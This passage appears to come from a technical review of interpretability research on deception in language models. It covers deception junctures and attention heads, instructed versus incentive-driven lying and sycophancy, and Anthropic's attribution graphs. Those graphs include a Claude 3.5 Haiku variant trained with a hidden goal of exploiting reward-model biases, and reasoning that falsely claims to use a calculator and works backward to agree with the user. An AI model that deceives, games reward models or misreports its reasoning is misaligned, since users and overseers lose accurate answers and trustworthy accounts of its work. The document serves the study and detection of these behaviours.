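To check the detected junctures, Merrill and Srivastava showed crowd workers excerpts from 100 deceptive runs. When an excerpt stopped just before the juncture, the majority of workers predicted deception in 26.1% of cases and called the rest unclear. When the excerpt included the juncture, the majority predicted deception in 78.7% of cases. In a second test, workers marked the first sentence where the decision became clear. In about a third of responses, they said it never became clear. Where they did choose a sentence, the majority choice matched the detected one 96.8% of the time. The junctures are therefore usually recognizable as decisions. The workers didn't see runs without a detected juncture,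 so these results don't apply to them.

### From the sentence to the heads

The second stage can explain only runs that have a juncture. For each one, Merrill and Srivastava keep the preceding text fixed and compare the deceptive sentence with an honest continuation of the same text. The design resembles OpenAI's pairs of good and bad completions, but here the candidates are attention heads, and their activations come from the two differing sentences instead of the shared prompt. Attribution patching, the first-order estimate of what patching would do, gives each head the score

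Σⱼ (zⱼᴴ − zⱼᴰ) · ∂m/∂zⱼᴰ

where zⱼᴴ and zⱼᴰ are the head's activations at the j-th token of the honest and the deceptive text, and m is the negative average log-probability of the deceptive sentence's tokens. A high score predicts that the honest activations would make the deceptive sentence less probable.

Merrill and Srivastava chose the heads using Bluff alone. They patched the top head, then the top 2, 4, 8 and so on, until the geometric mean probability per token of the deceptive sentence fell by at least half. They then tested the same heads on new Bluff examples and in the other environments. The percentages below are reductions in that probability.

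| Model | Heads chosen | Bluff, chosen heads | Bluff, random heads | Bluff, chosen heads with unrelated deceptive activations | Other environments, chosen heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 32 of 784 | 57.6% | 10.4% | 32.5% | 52.8% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 64 of 1,920 | 53.2% | 13.6% | 34.3% | 48.2% |
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 8 of 1,024 | 45.5% | 2.5% | 34.2% | 30.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 128 of 1,536 | 75.4% | 27.9% | 67.1% | 77.3% |

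The chosen heads clearly matter more than random ones. Random heads from the same layers had about as little effect as other random heads. The chosen heads also keep most of their effect in the other environments (three for R1-Distill Qwen-7B, four for the other models). It is less clear that they carry deception.

One reason is that the measure is the probability of one exact sentence. Halving the probability of each token in a 20-token sentence makes that sentence about a million times less probable, but the model could still write a different one that is just as deceptive. Merrill and Srivastava acknowledge that patching targets the sentence and not the behavior that follows.

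The other reason is the control in the fifth column, where they filled the chosen heads with activations from deceptive sentences in unrelated runs. The original sentence's probability still fell by 56% to 89% as much as it did with honest activations. They attribute this to the disruption that any foreign activations cause, which is plausible, but then some of the effect of honest activations is probably disruption too. These heads may also partly carry what the next sentence will say, whether or not it is deceptive. A closer control would be to patch in activations from a second deceptive continuation of the same text. If that reduced the sentence's probability as much as activations from an honest continuation do, the heads would be carrying the wording.

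Another of their experiments supports this. They trained classifiers to recognize junctures in four environments and tested them in the fifth. Classifiers that used the words of the text scored 0.47 to 0.54, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Those that used the model's attention patterns scored 0.64 to 0.73, so junctures in different environments have something internal in common. But attention patterns predicted honest junctures about equally well, at 0.66 to 0.71. The shared signal may therefore mark that the model is making a decision, whether it decides to deceive or to be honest.

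Steering gives more direct evidence about deception because it measures outcomes. For R1-Distill Qwen-7B, Merrill and Srivastava averaged the difference between honest and deceptive activations at the chosen heads over many Bluff sentences, which should cancel much of the effect of each sentence's wording. They added this average difference to the heads' activations while the model wrote its next 50 tokens, starting from ten points per environment where deception was likely. The deception rate fell in every environment, from 63.0% to 51.9% on average. They regard this drop as a lower bound on steering's effect, since the model can return to deception once steering stops.

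They report no test of whether patching or steering these heads damages other abilities. If the heads help the model commit to decisions in general, changing them could affect much more than deception.

### Lying when told to

Many earlier studies told a model to lie, which makes the lie easier to produce and recognize. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct factual questions, such as what the capital of Australia is, and told it to answer falsely. They then zero-ablated parts of the network to see which ones were necessary for lying.

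The important steps took place at the few formatting tokens that the chat template inserts between the question and the answer. Removing the MLPs there in layers 1 to 15 often made the model tell the truth despite the instruction to lie, but had much less effect when the model was supposed to be truthful. Huan and colleagues worked out the order of events by blocking attention between particular tokens. Information about the question's subject reaches the formatting tokens around layer 10, the instruction to lie reaches them around layers 11 and 12, and the result reaches the last token before the answer around layer 13.

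To find individual heads, they used a greedy search of the kind Mueller suggested, removing at each step the head whose removal most reduced lying. After they had removed 12 of the 1,024 heads, the model gave false answers no more often than it did by mistake when not told to lie. They measured success by the probability of the correct answer, so gibberish would not have counted, and the ablated model must still have retained the facts.

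The result shows that instructed lying depends on a small set of heads, but those heads may serve to read and apply the instruction. A model that no longer registers the words "tell a lie" will answer truthfully, even if it can still deceive for other reasons. Huan and colleagues also studied a salesperson with a motive to mislead customers, but there they steered the model along a direction instead of ablating the heads. They also used steering to test for side effects. At the strongest setting toward honesty, the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 61.3% to 59.7%.

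In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment in the opposite direction, taking average activations from runs in which the same Llama model had been told to lie and patching them into honest runs, one head at a time. Most heads had little effect, and the strongest were in layers 13 to 15. Patching the top few together recovered most of the shift toward the false answer, while patching the same number of random heads had almost no effect. Huan and colleagues had also found their most important single heads in layers 13 and 15. Their experiment tested whether heads were necessary for lying, and the patching experiment tested whether they were sufficient, so the agreement is good evidence that the middle layers matter for instructed lying in this model.

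These heads may not be specific to lying either. Yang and colleagues found that the model first represents whether a statement is true, then in later layers the direction separating true from false rotates until it nearly reverses. The direction separating left from right rotated similarly when the model described a table from the point of view of someone sitting opposite. The model may have a general way of converting the answer it first computes into the one the task requires.

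### Instructed and incentive-driven deception

Indirect comparisons suggest a partial overlap between lying under instruction and lying under an incentive, but no study described here has ablated or patched the same heads in the same model in both cases.

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared the directions for instructed and incentive-driven deception in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. While the model wrote its answers, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrications and 0.44 for omissions, compared with about 0.01 by chance. At the last token of the prompt, the similarities were 0.05 and 0.01. A classifier at that token predicted which incentive prompts would lead to deception with 53% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. This is what one would expect if incentives leave the outcome open until the model starts writing, as in many of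 Merrill and Srivastava's runs.

Steering transferred between the two settings better than those similarities would suggest. On prompts that gave the model an incentive to omit something, the average omission score was 49.7 out of 100. Steering against the instructed direction lowered it to 17.4, and against the incentive-driven direction to 14.0. Both directions came from the last prompt token, where they are nearly perpendicular. As with refusal, successful steering therefore doesn't show a common source.

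Yang and colleagues compared the two settings by following activations through the layers. A classifier trained to distinguish honest from lying runs under instructions was 90% accurate on such runs and 68% accurate on incentive-driven ones. When trained on incentive-driven runs, it was 82% accurate on those and 76% accurate on instructed ones. Accuracy dropped across settings but stayed well above the 33% expected from guessing among the three classes, so the settings have much in common, but each also has its own patterns.

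*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) compared the top attention heads for instructed lying with those for sycophancy, rather than for incentives such as money. Sycophancy is a useful intermediate case because the user's mistaken opinion puts pressure on the model without any instruction to lie. Pandey ranked heads by how much their output differed between two kinds of prompt. In seven models, between 25% and 74% of the top heads for instructed lying were also top heads for sycophancy.

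A shared head need not do the same thing in both tasks. Pandey found that many of the heads involved in judging facts were also involved in agreeing with a user's opinion on a contested question, but wrote in a nearly perpendicular direction when the model agreed with an opinion. In Gemma-2-2B, zeroing the heads shared by sycophancy and judgments of factual truth raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while factual accuracy stayed about the same. Those heads had suppressed false agreement, whereas removing the heads that Huan and colleagues found made the model more truthful.

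A direct test would be feasible because R1-Distill Llama-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct come from the same base model, so their heads can be matched one to one. Researchers could ablate the 12 heads for instructed lying in R1-Distill at its junctures, and R1-Distill's eight heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct when it is told to lie. If ablating each set affected deception only in that set's original setting, studies of instructed lying would be a poor guide to where deception starts in ordinary use.

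### Mistakes labeled as lies

Both stages depend on which outcomes are labeled deceptive. In the maze game, the guide may recommend a longer route because it earns more that way, or because it has made a mistake. Suppose it misreads its instructions and writes "so the exit must be to the right." Most continuations from that sentence will recommend going right, so p̂(k) will jump and the mistake will look like a commitment to deceive. The sampling works equally well for any outcome, and Merrill and Srivastava propose using it for wrong answers and hallucinations. A juncture counts as deceptive only because of how the outcomes were labeled, so any errors in the labels carry over into the trace.

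Merrill and Srivastava partly control for competence. The guide's prompt lists the shortest directions, so the model doesn't have to solve the maze. Every deceptive run also has an honest counterpart from the same situation, which shows that the model can give the right answer at least some of the time. But neither control rules out occasional mistakes, and they concede that the maze label conflates poor choices with deceptive intent.

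The other environments differ in how easily a mistake could pass for a lie. In Car Sales, the model has to select an action called "conceal issue", which is hard to do by accident. In Bluff, it plays cards by giving their positions in its hand, so if it miscounts, an honest play could be labeled a lie. For the second stage, this risk matters more than the maze, because all the heads were chosen on Bluff. The juncture figures don't depend much on the maze. Without it, the share of deceptive runs with a juncture would range from about 16% to 52% across the four models, instead of 16% to 58%.

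Some studies use stricter labels for deception. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for models that use tools, counts a failed task as deception only if the model also told the user something materially misleading about the task, its actions or the result. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tests customer-service agents that could save a company money by denying customers what they are owed. Before each conversation, the same model answers a neutral question about what the customer is entitled to, and only cases it gets right count toward the deception score. With this check, most of the 18 models still deceived more when told to than under the incentive alone, so ignorance doesn't explain the difference between the two settings. Huan and colleagues took a similar precaution by choosing questions that the model rarely got wrong when answering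 honestly.

Researchers could run the same check on the maze by giving the guide the same map without the payment and asking for a direction along a shortest route. If the guide chose a longer route 30% of the time with the payment and 25% without it, most of the apparent deception would probably be error.

A model can know the truth and give a false answer without intending to deceive. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) reserve the term "strategic deception" for systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. They argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label this way. The model may instead be playing a role, which is a natural reading of Bluff, where the rules allow lying, or it may have learned a habit that happens to mislead people. A prompt can also change what the model treats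 as true, so a model that answers a neutral question correctly may not hold the same belief under an incentive.

Smith and colleagues recommend changing the situation to see whether the behavior changes. In the maze game, researchers could tell the guide that the explorer can see the whole map. A false direction would no longer benefit the guide, because the explorer could challenge it and move ahead two steps. A guide that was deceiving strategically should stop, while one that kept recommending the longer route would more likely be making a mistake or following a habit.

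## Attribution graphs: Anthropic's traces of Claude 3.5 Haiku

Merrill and Srivastava traced a deceptive answer to a set of attention heads, but didn't show what each head contributed or how one step led to the next. An attribution graph is meant to show those steps. It starts from a single output token and maps the features that led to it, back through every layer to the words of the prompt. In March 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published two papers on these graphs. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model.

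### Replacing the MLPs

The MLPs are a major obstacle to tracing a token backward. Their neurons respond to unrelated things, and they are nonlinear, so one neuron's effect on a later one depends on what else is active. A sparse autoencoder helps with only the first problem, because it describes the activations at one point in the network, not the computation that leads to the next. A transcoder addresses both. Researchers train it to predict an MLP's output from its input, using a sparse dictionary of features like an autoencoder's.

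Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗ xₗ)
ŷₗ = D₁→ₗ a₁ + … + Dₗ→ₗ aₗ

Here xₗ is the residual stream at layer l, aₗ holds the activations of that layer's features, and ŷₗ is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets an activation to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. Training fits the matrices E and D to keep both the prediction error and a penalty on active features small, so this method also relies on a preference for sparsity.

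Cross-layer transcoder features write to many layers at once, which makes the graphs simpler. When Ameisen and colleagues traced the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" with a separate transcoder for each layer, they found a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version reduced these to features in the first layer. The shorter path is easier to read, but it misrepresents the original model if that model builds up the signal step by step.

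The dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token. Ameisen and colleagues substitute the transcoder for all of a model's MLPs and call the result the replacement model. They tested this method on a smaller research model with 18 layers, and the best replacement model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. The test used only prompts where the original was right but less than 80% confident, so it left out the easiest tokens.

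### Building the graph backward

Because the substitute is wrong half the time, Ameisen and colleagues correct it for each prompt they study. They run the original model, record the difference between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction, and add that difference to the substitute as an error term. They also freeze the attention patterns, which are the weights each head gives to earlier tokens, and the scaling factors that normalize the residual stream. With these corrections, the substitute's activations and logits match the original's exactly on that prompt.

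Freezing these quantities also makes the input to each feature a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes. A node can be a token of the prompt, an active feature, an error term or an output logit. The edge from a source s to a target t has the weight

A(s → t) = aₛ · w(s → t)

where aₛ is the source's activation and w(s → t) is the amount by which the target's input rises for each unit of the source. This is activation times gradient again, but within the substitute it is exact, because no nonlinear step lies between the two nodes.

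Take a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and a graph with only three nodes: a "Dallas" feature, a "Texas" feature and the logit for "Austin". Let the activations be 2 for Dallas and 3 for Texas. If the linear weights are 2 from Texas to Austin, 0.5 from Dallas to Austin and 1.5 from Dallas to Texas, the edges are

Texas → Austin: 3 × 2 = 6
Dallas → Austin: 2 × 0.5 = 1
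Dallas → Texas: 2 × 1.5 = 3

Texas contributes 6 of the logit's 7, and Dallas contributes the other 1 directly. The Texas activation of 3 comes entirely from Dallas.

Real graphs can have millions of edges even for short prompts, so the algorithm next prunes them. To measure each node's influence on the output, it divides each edge's weight by the total weight of all edges entering the same node, ignoring signs. It then multiplies these shares along each path from the node to the output and adds up the paths. In the example, Texas has an influence of 6/7, or 86%. Dallas has the same 6/7 through Texas plus 1/7 directly, for a total of 100%. The algorithm then drops the nodes with the least influence. By default, this cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and loses about 20% of the explained behavior. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the cutoff is arbitrary. For one prompt about an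 acronym, the default kept 55 nodes, while slightly different settings kept 27 or 137.

Finally, the researchers read examples of text that activate each remaining feature, label the features, and group those with similar roles. They do this by hand, so the published diagrams also reflect their judgment about which features belong together.

### Why an exact match is not enough

The error terms guarantee that the substitute matches the original, so the match is not evidence that the graph is right. A transcoder with no features would match just as well, because the error terms would then contain the entire output of every MLP.

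Even a graph without errors can show the wrong mechanism. Suppose the Texas feature in the original model depends on another activation, F, instead of Dallas. If F and Dallas always have the same value in the training text, a transcoder that relies on Dallas will predict Texas perfectly and produce the three-node graph above. If we now set Dallas to 0 and leave F at 2, Texas and the logit should both fall to 0 according to the graph, but in the original model Texas stays at 3 and the logit falls only from 7 to 6.

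Ameisen and colleagues use the term mechanistic faithfulness for how well the two models agree when perturbed in this way. To test it, they change features in the original model and compare the effects with the graph's predictions. Lindsey and colleagues did this for the real Dallas prompt. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital. Replacing the Texas features with California features changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento. The original model therefore uses an intermediate step for the state, although the real graph also has a shortcut from Dallas to Austin, as in the example.

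More systematic tests gave mixed results. For pairs of features, the influence calculated from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how much ablating the earlier feature changed the later one. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same perturbation in the original model and the substitute model, the resulting changes one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, so a graph is more reliable for short steps than for long chains.

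The design of these experiments guarantees some of their agreement with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues apply each perturbation over a range of layers and hold the rest of the MLP outputs in that range fixed, so direct effects on features inside the range have to match the graph. They therefore regard effects on the model's output as the most important evidence.

The perturbations are also large. Multiplying an activation by 0 removes its contribution. Multiplying it by −1 changes the activation twice as much as removing it does, and multiplying by −10 changes it eleven times as much. The experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly use negative factors. This makes them closer to steering than to ablation, so, like OpenAI's steering tests, they don't measure how much a group of features contributed to the original answer.

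### A refusal

Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce a toxic gas when mixed. Lindsey and colleagues traced the "I" at the start of the refusal, because Anthropic had trained the model to begin refusals with "I apologize".

In the graph, features for cleaning and for the two chemicals lead to features for the danger of mixing the chemicals. These activate features for harmful requests, which activate features for refusing. The refusal features make "I" more probable. Together with features that represent the assistant's role, they also suppress a separate group of features for warning a user about a danger.

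The researchers then suppressed one group at a time and let the model answer:

| Suppressed features | Model's answer |
|---|---|
| Danger of mixing bleach and ammonia | Writes the advertisement, with a warning later on |
| Harmful requests | Writes something like a public safety announcement |
| Conversation between a human and an assistant | Starts with a warning instead of a refusal |

The differences between these answers are good evidence for the graph. When the researchers suppressed only the harmful-request features, the model still described the danger, as expected if knowledge of the danger comes earlier in the chain. If the large perturbations had simply damaged the model's ability to refuse, the three answers should have been very similar.

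Lindsey and colleagues knew before they started how the model would respond, why the request was dangerous and which token would mark the refusal. Most people could have guessed the chain from danger to refusal. The suppressed warning is less obvious, as is the separation between recognizing a harmful request and refusing it. This separation leads them to suggest that the refusal direction in earlier studies may represent harm in general rather than refusal itself. They add that Claude 3.5 Haiku may simply have had stronger safety training than the models in those studies, so that stopping a refusal requires intervening at an earlier stage.

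They also examined graphs for 200 harmful requests and found several dozen features that were consistently influential when the model refused. These features fell loosely into several groups, which is consistent with the shared core and category-specific features that Joad and colleagues found in Gemma. Many of the features that feed into the general "harmful request" features represent particular harms, such as blackmail, and are active mostly in ordinary text. Transcoders trained only on pretraining text had very few refusal features. Fine-tuning may therefore have connected the model's existing concepts of harm to a new, general response.

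### A hidden goal

The second trace concerns a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Marks and colleagues trained to have a hidden goal. Developers often train language models with a reward model, which scores their answers. Marks and colleagues first trained Haiku on fictional documents about an Oxford study that found odd biases in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases and penalized it for mentioning them. The model began to exploit the remaining biases too, which suggests that it had learned to please reward models in general.

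Lindsey and colleagues trained a new transcoder for this model and found a feature that, in ordinary text, was active almost only in passages about the fictional study or its biases. But it was also active in all 100 short conversations they tried, whatever the subject. When they presented the same 100 questions and statements without the conversation format, the feature was active in only one, a request for a poem, and one of the biases concerned poems. The researchers had expected the model to represent its goal only where the goal was relevant.

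One of the biases was a preference for poems ending with a verse about the poem itself. Marks and colleagues had never trained the model to add such verses, but it often did. Lindsey and colleagues traced the word "And" that began one of these verses. In the graph, the conversation format activates the bias features, which combine with features for poetry to activate features for adding a closing note. Multiplying the bias features by −10 lowered the probability of an extra verse from about 48% to 12%.

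The same intervention worked on an answer about law schools. Without it, 42% of 50 samples went on to recommend calling 911 about crimes and 56% encouraged the user to vote, both of which the fictional reward models rate highly. With the bias features suppressed, the figures were 6% and 0%.

A third output had two sources. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate", which Marks and colleagues had trained it to recommend. The bias features contributed only weakly. Features for things like herbs, which have no particular connection to chocolate, contributed more, so the model had apparently also learned a direct habit of recommending chocolate whenever the subject was food.

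Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables", but this doesn't establish that the answer needed this weaker route. The suppression multiplied the features by a negative factor, which turned the route's support for chocolate into opposition. That opposition could outweigh the habit even if the habit alone would have been enough to produce the answer. Setting the bias features to 0 would be a fairer test.

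Here too, the researchers already knew the goal, the list of biases and which biases the training had rewarded. They picked out five further bias features partly because these promoted words connected with the known biases. The transcoder's training text also included the fictional documents, which gave it the chance to learn a feature for them. An auditor without those documents might have had no such feature to find, or might not have recognized it. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a graph can show how a known goal affects an answer than that it can reveal an unknown goal. Still, because the feature was constantly active, auditors might find such a feature by checking which features are tied to the assistant's role in every conversation, as Lindsey and colleagues propose.

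### Reasoning that did not match the computation

For the third trace, Lindsey and colleagues compared three arithmetic problems. In each, the model had to multiply a number by 5 and round down, and its written reasoning reached a point where the next token was "8".

| Number to multiply | User's suggested answer | Model's written step | Apparent source of the "8" |
|---|---|---|---|
| √0.64 | 4 | √0.64 = 0.8 | The square root of 64 |
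| cos(23423) | None | −0.8939, "using a calculator" | A guess |
| cos(23423) | 4 | cos(23423) ≈ 0.8 | The suggested 4, divided by 5 |

This is a clear case of the inverse problem, since the same token had three different causes. The model had no calculator, so the second explanation was false. The problem with the third is harder to detect from the text, because the true cosine is about 0.755, which does round to 0.8, so the step looks like ordinary rounding. But 5 × 0.755 is about 3.8, so the correct answer, rounded down, is 3, not the 4 that the user suggested and the model confirmed.

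In the graph for the third problem, features for the user's answer, 4, and for the coming multiplication by 5 lead to a feature group for "4 divided by 5 is 0.8", which leads to "8". The model seems to have worked backwards from the user's answer to find a cosine that would lead to it. The researchers multiplied five feature groups along this route by −5, one group at a time. "8" had a probability of 67% before these interventions, and each one made another digit the most probable.

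The best confirmation comes from a simpler test, because it doesn't involve the transcoder. When Lindsey and colleagues changed the user's suggestion to 1, 2 or 3, the model wrote that the cosine was 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6, and agreed with the user each time. In the square-root problem, it ended with the correct answer, 4, whatever the user suggested. Someone without access to the model's weights could have run this test and concluded that the suggestion was influencing the reasoning. The graph adds the explanation that the model divided the suggestion by 5 to get the cosine.

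The researchers say they had a clear guess about the result before they traced these prompts, so the case does not simulate an audit in which nobody knows what to look for. The graph also leaves out an important cause. It takes as given that the model attended to the user's suggestion and doesn't show why.

### What the graphs leave out

That omission results from freezing the attention patterns. A graph shows what information a head moved, but not why the head selected it. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph for the answer "B" shows that the model drew on the tokens around option B, but not how it determined that 1945 was correct. They found many cases where this made the graphs essentially useless. The gap is serious for tracing deception because the candidate parts in several earlier studies were attention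 heads.

Error terms leave another gap, because an error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so any path traced back to it stops there. When Ameisen and colleagues traced a refusal of a harmful request with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were errors, and they couldn't find out what had activated the refusal features. Errors at least show how much of the computation is unexplained. A prompt unlike the transcoder's training text tends to produce more of them, and unusual prompts are often the ones that produce unwanted outputs.

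Graphs also omit inactive features by default, even though an output can depend on a feature being inactive. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for being unable to answer are active by default in conversations, and features for familiar names suppress them. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named one he did not write. The familiar-name features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. The model therefore seems to have given the false answer partly because features that would have prevented it were suppressed. Lindsey and colleagues found this mechanism only by comparing prompts with familiar and unfamiliar names. Explaining why a model did not refuse a request involves the same difficulty.

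This case also includes a failed prediction. Activating the "unknown name" features should have made the model decline a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan, but the model did not decline, even when the features were activated strongly enough to break it. Such failures were uncommon in the published cases.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published traces come from that quarter. Each graph explains one token, and they had not scaled the method to prompts longer than about a hundred tokens. They warn that a search that finds nothing would be only modest evidence that a model is safe, because the method could easily have missed the relevant computation.

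### Automating the analysis

Interpreting a single graph by hand can take more than an hour. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates this work. It traces circuits of ordinary MLP neurons, so it needs no transcoder and has no reconstruction errors. It scores each neuron by its activation times the gradient of the five highest logits, with the nonlinear steps frozen, and keeps the neurons that score above a threshold.

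The system then groups the neurons by two profiles. One measures how much each word of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation, and the other how much the neuron contributed to each of the likely next tokens. The similarity of two neurons is the harmonic mean of the similarities of their profiles, with negative values set to 0. If the two values are 0.9 and 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.5, but the harmonic mean is

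2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.18

so neurons end up together only if they respond to similar words and also have similar effects. With 16 groups, only 0.1% of the pairs within a group had entirely opposite effects on the output, compared with 14% to 20% for standard clustering methods.

Language models write a label for each group, and other models predict the group's profiles from the label alone. On eight groups from a circuit for the Dallas question, predictions from the automatic labels had an average correlation of 0.77 with the true input profiles, about the same as for an expert's labels (0.78). For effects on the output, the automatic labels did better, at 0.81 compared with 0.65. However, the automatic system had an advantage because it could choose the best of 20 candidate labels by the same score.

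Arora and colleagues then applied the system to harmful medical advice from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Earlier work had found a prompt that sometimes led to such advice and measured how often 150 variants of it did so. The system traced the start of the model's answer to every variant and sorted the neurons into 20 groups. To test a group, the researchers set the activations of all its neurons to 0 or doubled them, then had another model judge 50 new answers to the original prompt. Without any change, 28% of the answers were harmful.

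| What the group's label describes | Neurons | Harmful answers, group set to 0 | Harmful answers, group doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirecting talk of pills toward safety | 13 | 88% | 20% |
| A cue in the request | 23 | 12% | 90% |
| Medication reminders | 51 | 0% | 52% |
| Deflecting medication questions toward safety | 23 | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe advice about pills | 38 | 56% | 38% |

The results are clearest for the first two groups. Harmful advice was less common in variants where the first group had a higher attribution score (a correlation of −0.70) and more common where the second group did (0.71), and the intervention results are consistent with both correlations. Setting the first group to 0 also raised the share of incoherent answers from 5% to 21%, and doubling the second raised it to 13%, so the interventions did some general damage.

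The last two groups do the opposite of what their labels suggest. Removing the neurons that supposedly deflect questions toward safety eliminated harmful answers, and removing those for unsafe advice doubled them. The correlations across variants, −0.57 and 0.24, were consistent with the labels, so they would not have revealed the problem. One possible reason for the mismatch is that the system traced only the first token of the answer, while the intervention affected the whole answer. A label that predicts a group's profiles well can still be wrong about how the group affects the model's behavior.

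## Exhaustive counts: an XOR network and groups of twelve neurons

Each trace of Claude 3.5 Haiku led to one explanation, which the researchers tested by changing the features in it. Other explanations might have passed the same test. Finding out requires testing every candidate, which is feasible only when there are few. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) does this for tiny networks trained on logic functions, and *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) does it for groups of twelve neurons in pretrained language models.

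### Many ways to compute XOR

XOR, short for "exclusive or", takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. One way to compute it is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1:

(A or B) and not (A and B)

Another is to check for each of the two acceptable cases:

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

The formulas always give the same output but use different intermediate steps, so one can ask which steps a network that computes XOR uses and which neurons carry them out.

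Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They then searched it in two ways, each corresponding to a common strategy in the field.

The circuit-first search looks for a part of the network that computes XOR and then interprets it. The network has 18 connections, so there are at most 2¹⁸ = 262,144 sets of connections to try. Méloux and colleagues ran each set, or circuit, with the rest of the network removed, and called it perfect if it computed XOR without errors. They then tried to assign a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to every neuron in each perfect circuit, so that the gate's 0s and 1s matched the neuron's activations. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

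The algorithm-first search starts with a formula and looks for neurons that could hold its intermediate values. The test is activation patching, applied to the formula and the network in parallel. Suppose a certain neuron is the candidate for "A and B" in the first formula above. With A = B = 1, the formula outputs 0. Now replace the value of "A and B" with the one it has when A = 1 and B = 0, which is 0. The formula becomes

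(1 or 1) and not 0 = 1

If the neuron holds "A and B", giving it the activation it has when A = 1 and B = 0 should also change the network's output to 1. Two binary inputs give four cases, so there are 16 pairs of original and replacement input. A mapping assigns each of the formula's intermediate values to a place in the network. It is perfect if the formula and the network agree on all 16 pairs for every intermediate value. Méloux and colleagues tested only two formulas and found 159 perfect mappings, including some for each formula.

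This small network therefore had no unique circuit, no unique interpretation of a given circuit, no unique formula and no unique location for a given formula.

### How different the alternatives are

Many of the 45,543 interpretations are closely related. Méloux and colleagues list examples from another XOR network of the same size, which had 59 perfect circuits and 114,230 interpretations. They print all 24 interpretations of one of those circuits.

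Some of the 24 differ in the cutoff above which an activation counts as 1 rather than 0. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.9 when neither input is 1, 0.3 when one input is 1, and 0 when both are. With a cutoff of 0.1, the neuron counts as 1 unless both inputs are 1, so it means "not both". With a cutoff of 0.6, it counts as 1 only when neither input is 1, so it means "neither". Both neurons in the circuit's first layer can be read either way.

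Other interpretations differ only in a situation that never arises. Whenever "neither" is true, "not both" is also true, so a later neuron that responds to "not both, or neither" is on in exactly the same cases as one that responds to "not both" alone. The list includes these as separate interpretations, although no input to the network could distinguish them. Merging all interpretations that differ only in this way reduces the 24 to 6. A researcher could distinguish them by forcing the two earlier neurons into the impossible combination and observing the later one, but the circuit-first search does not include such interventions.

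The algorithm-first search found fewer candidates in this network. Of 56 formulas for XOR, four had perfect mappings, 12 in total. Two of the four formulas are rewordings of each other, "(A or B) and not (A and B)" and "not ((A and B) or neither)". They use the same neurons with the meanings of 0 and 1 swapped, so they are hardly competing explanations of the mechanism. The ambiguity about location is more substantial, because two different neurons in the first layer could each hold "A or B", and both passed every test.

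The raw counts therefore exaggerate the number of distinct mechanisms, but the number that remains is still more than one.

Preferring the sparsest circuit would remove some duplicates, such as a circuit that differs from another only by one harmless extra connection. It would still leave two possible locations for "A or B", because both mappings use the same number of neurons. It wouldn't settle the interpretation either, because the circuit with 24 interpretations was among the 12 sparsest of the 59. Méloux and colleagues also question whether one extra node is a good reason to dismiss a candidate that works in an entirely different way. In their experiments, neither simplicity nor sparsity identified a single explanation.

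### Larger networks and more tasks

Larger networks allow more combinations of neurons, but training might leave most of the extra neurons unused. Méloux and colleagues varied the hidden layers from two neurons each to five. Among networks where the searches found anything, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median for perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. The true numbers of circuits and interpretations are higher, because the search covered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

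Learning several tasks had the opposite effect. When a network with three neurons per layer had to compute several logic functions at once, the number of explanations per function fell significantly as the number of functions rose to four, with no clear change beyond that. A network that computes more functions presumably has fewer spare neurons that could serve as alternatives. This gives some hope that language models, which do many things with the same weights, have fewer explanations for each behavior. But they are also vastly larger, and the experiments don't show which effect would be stronger.

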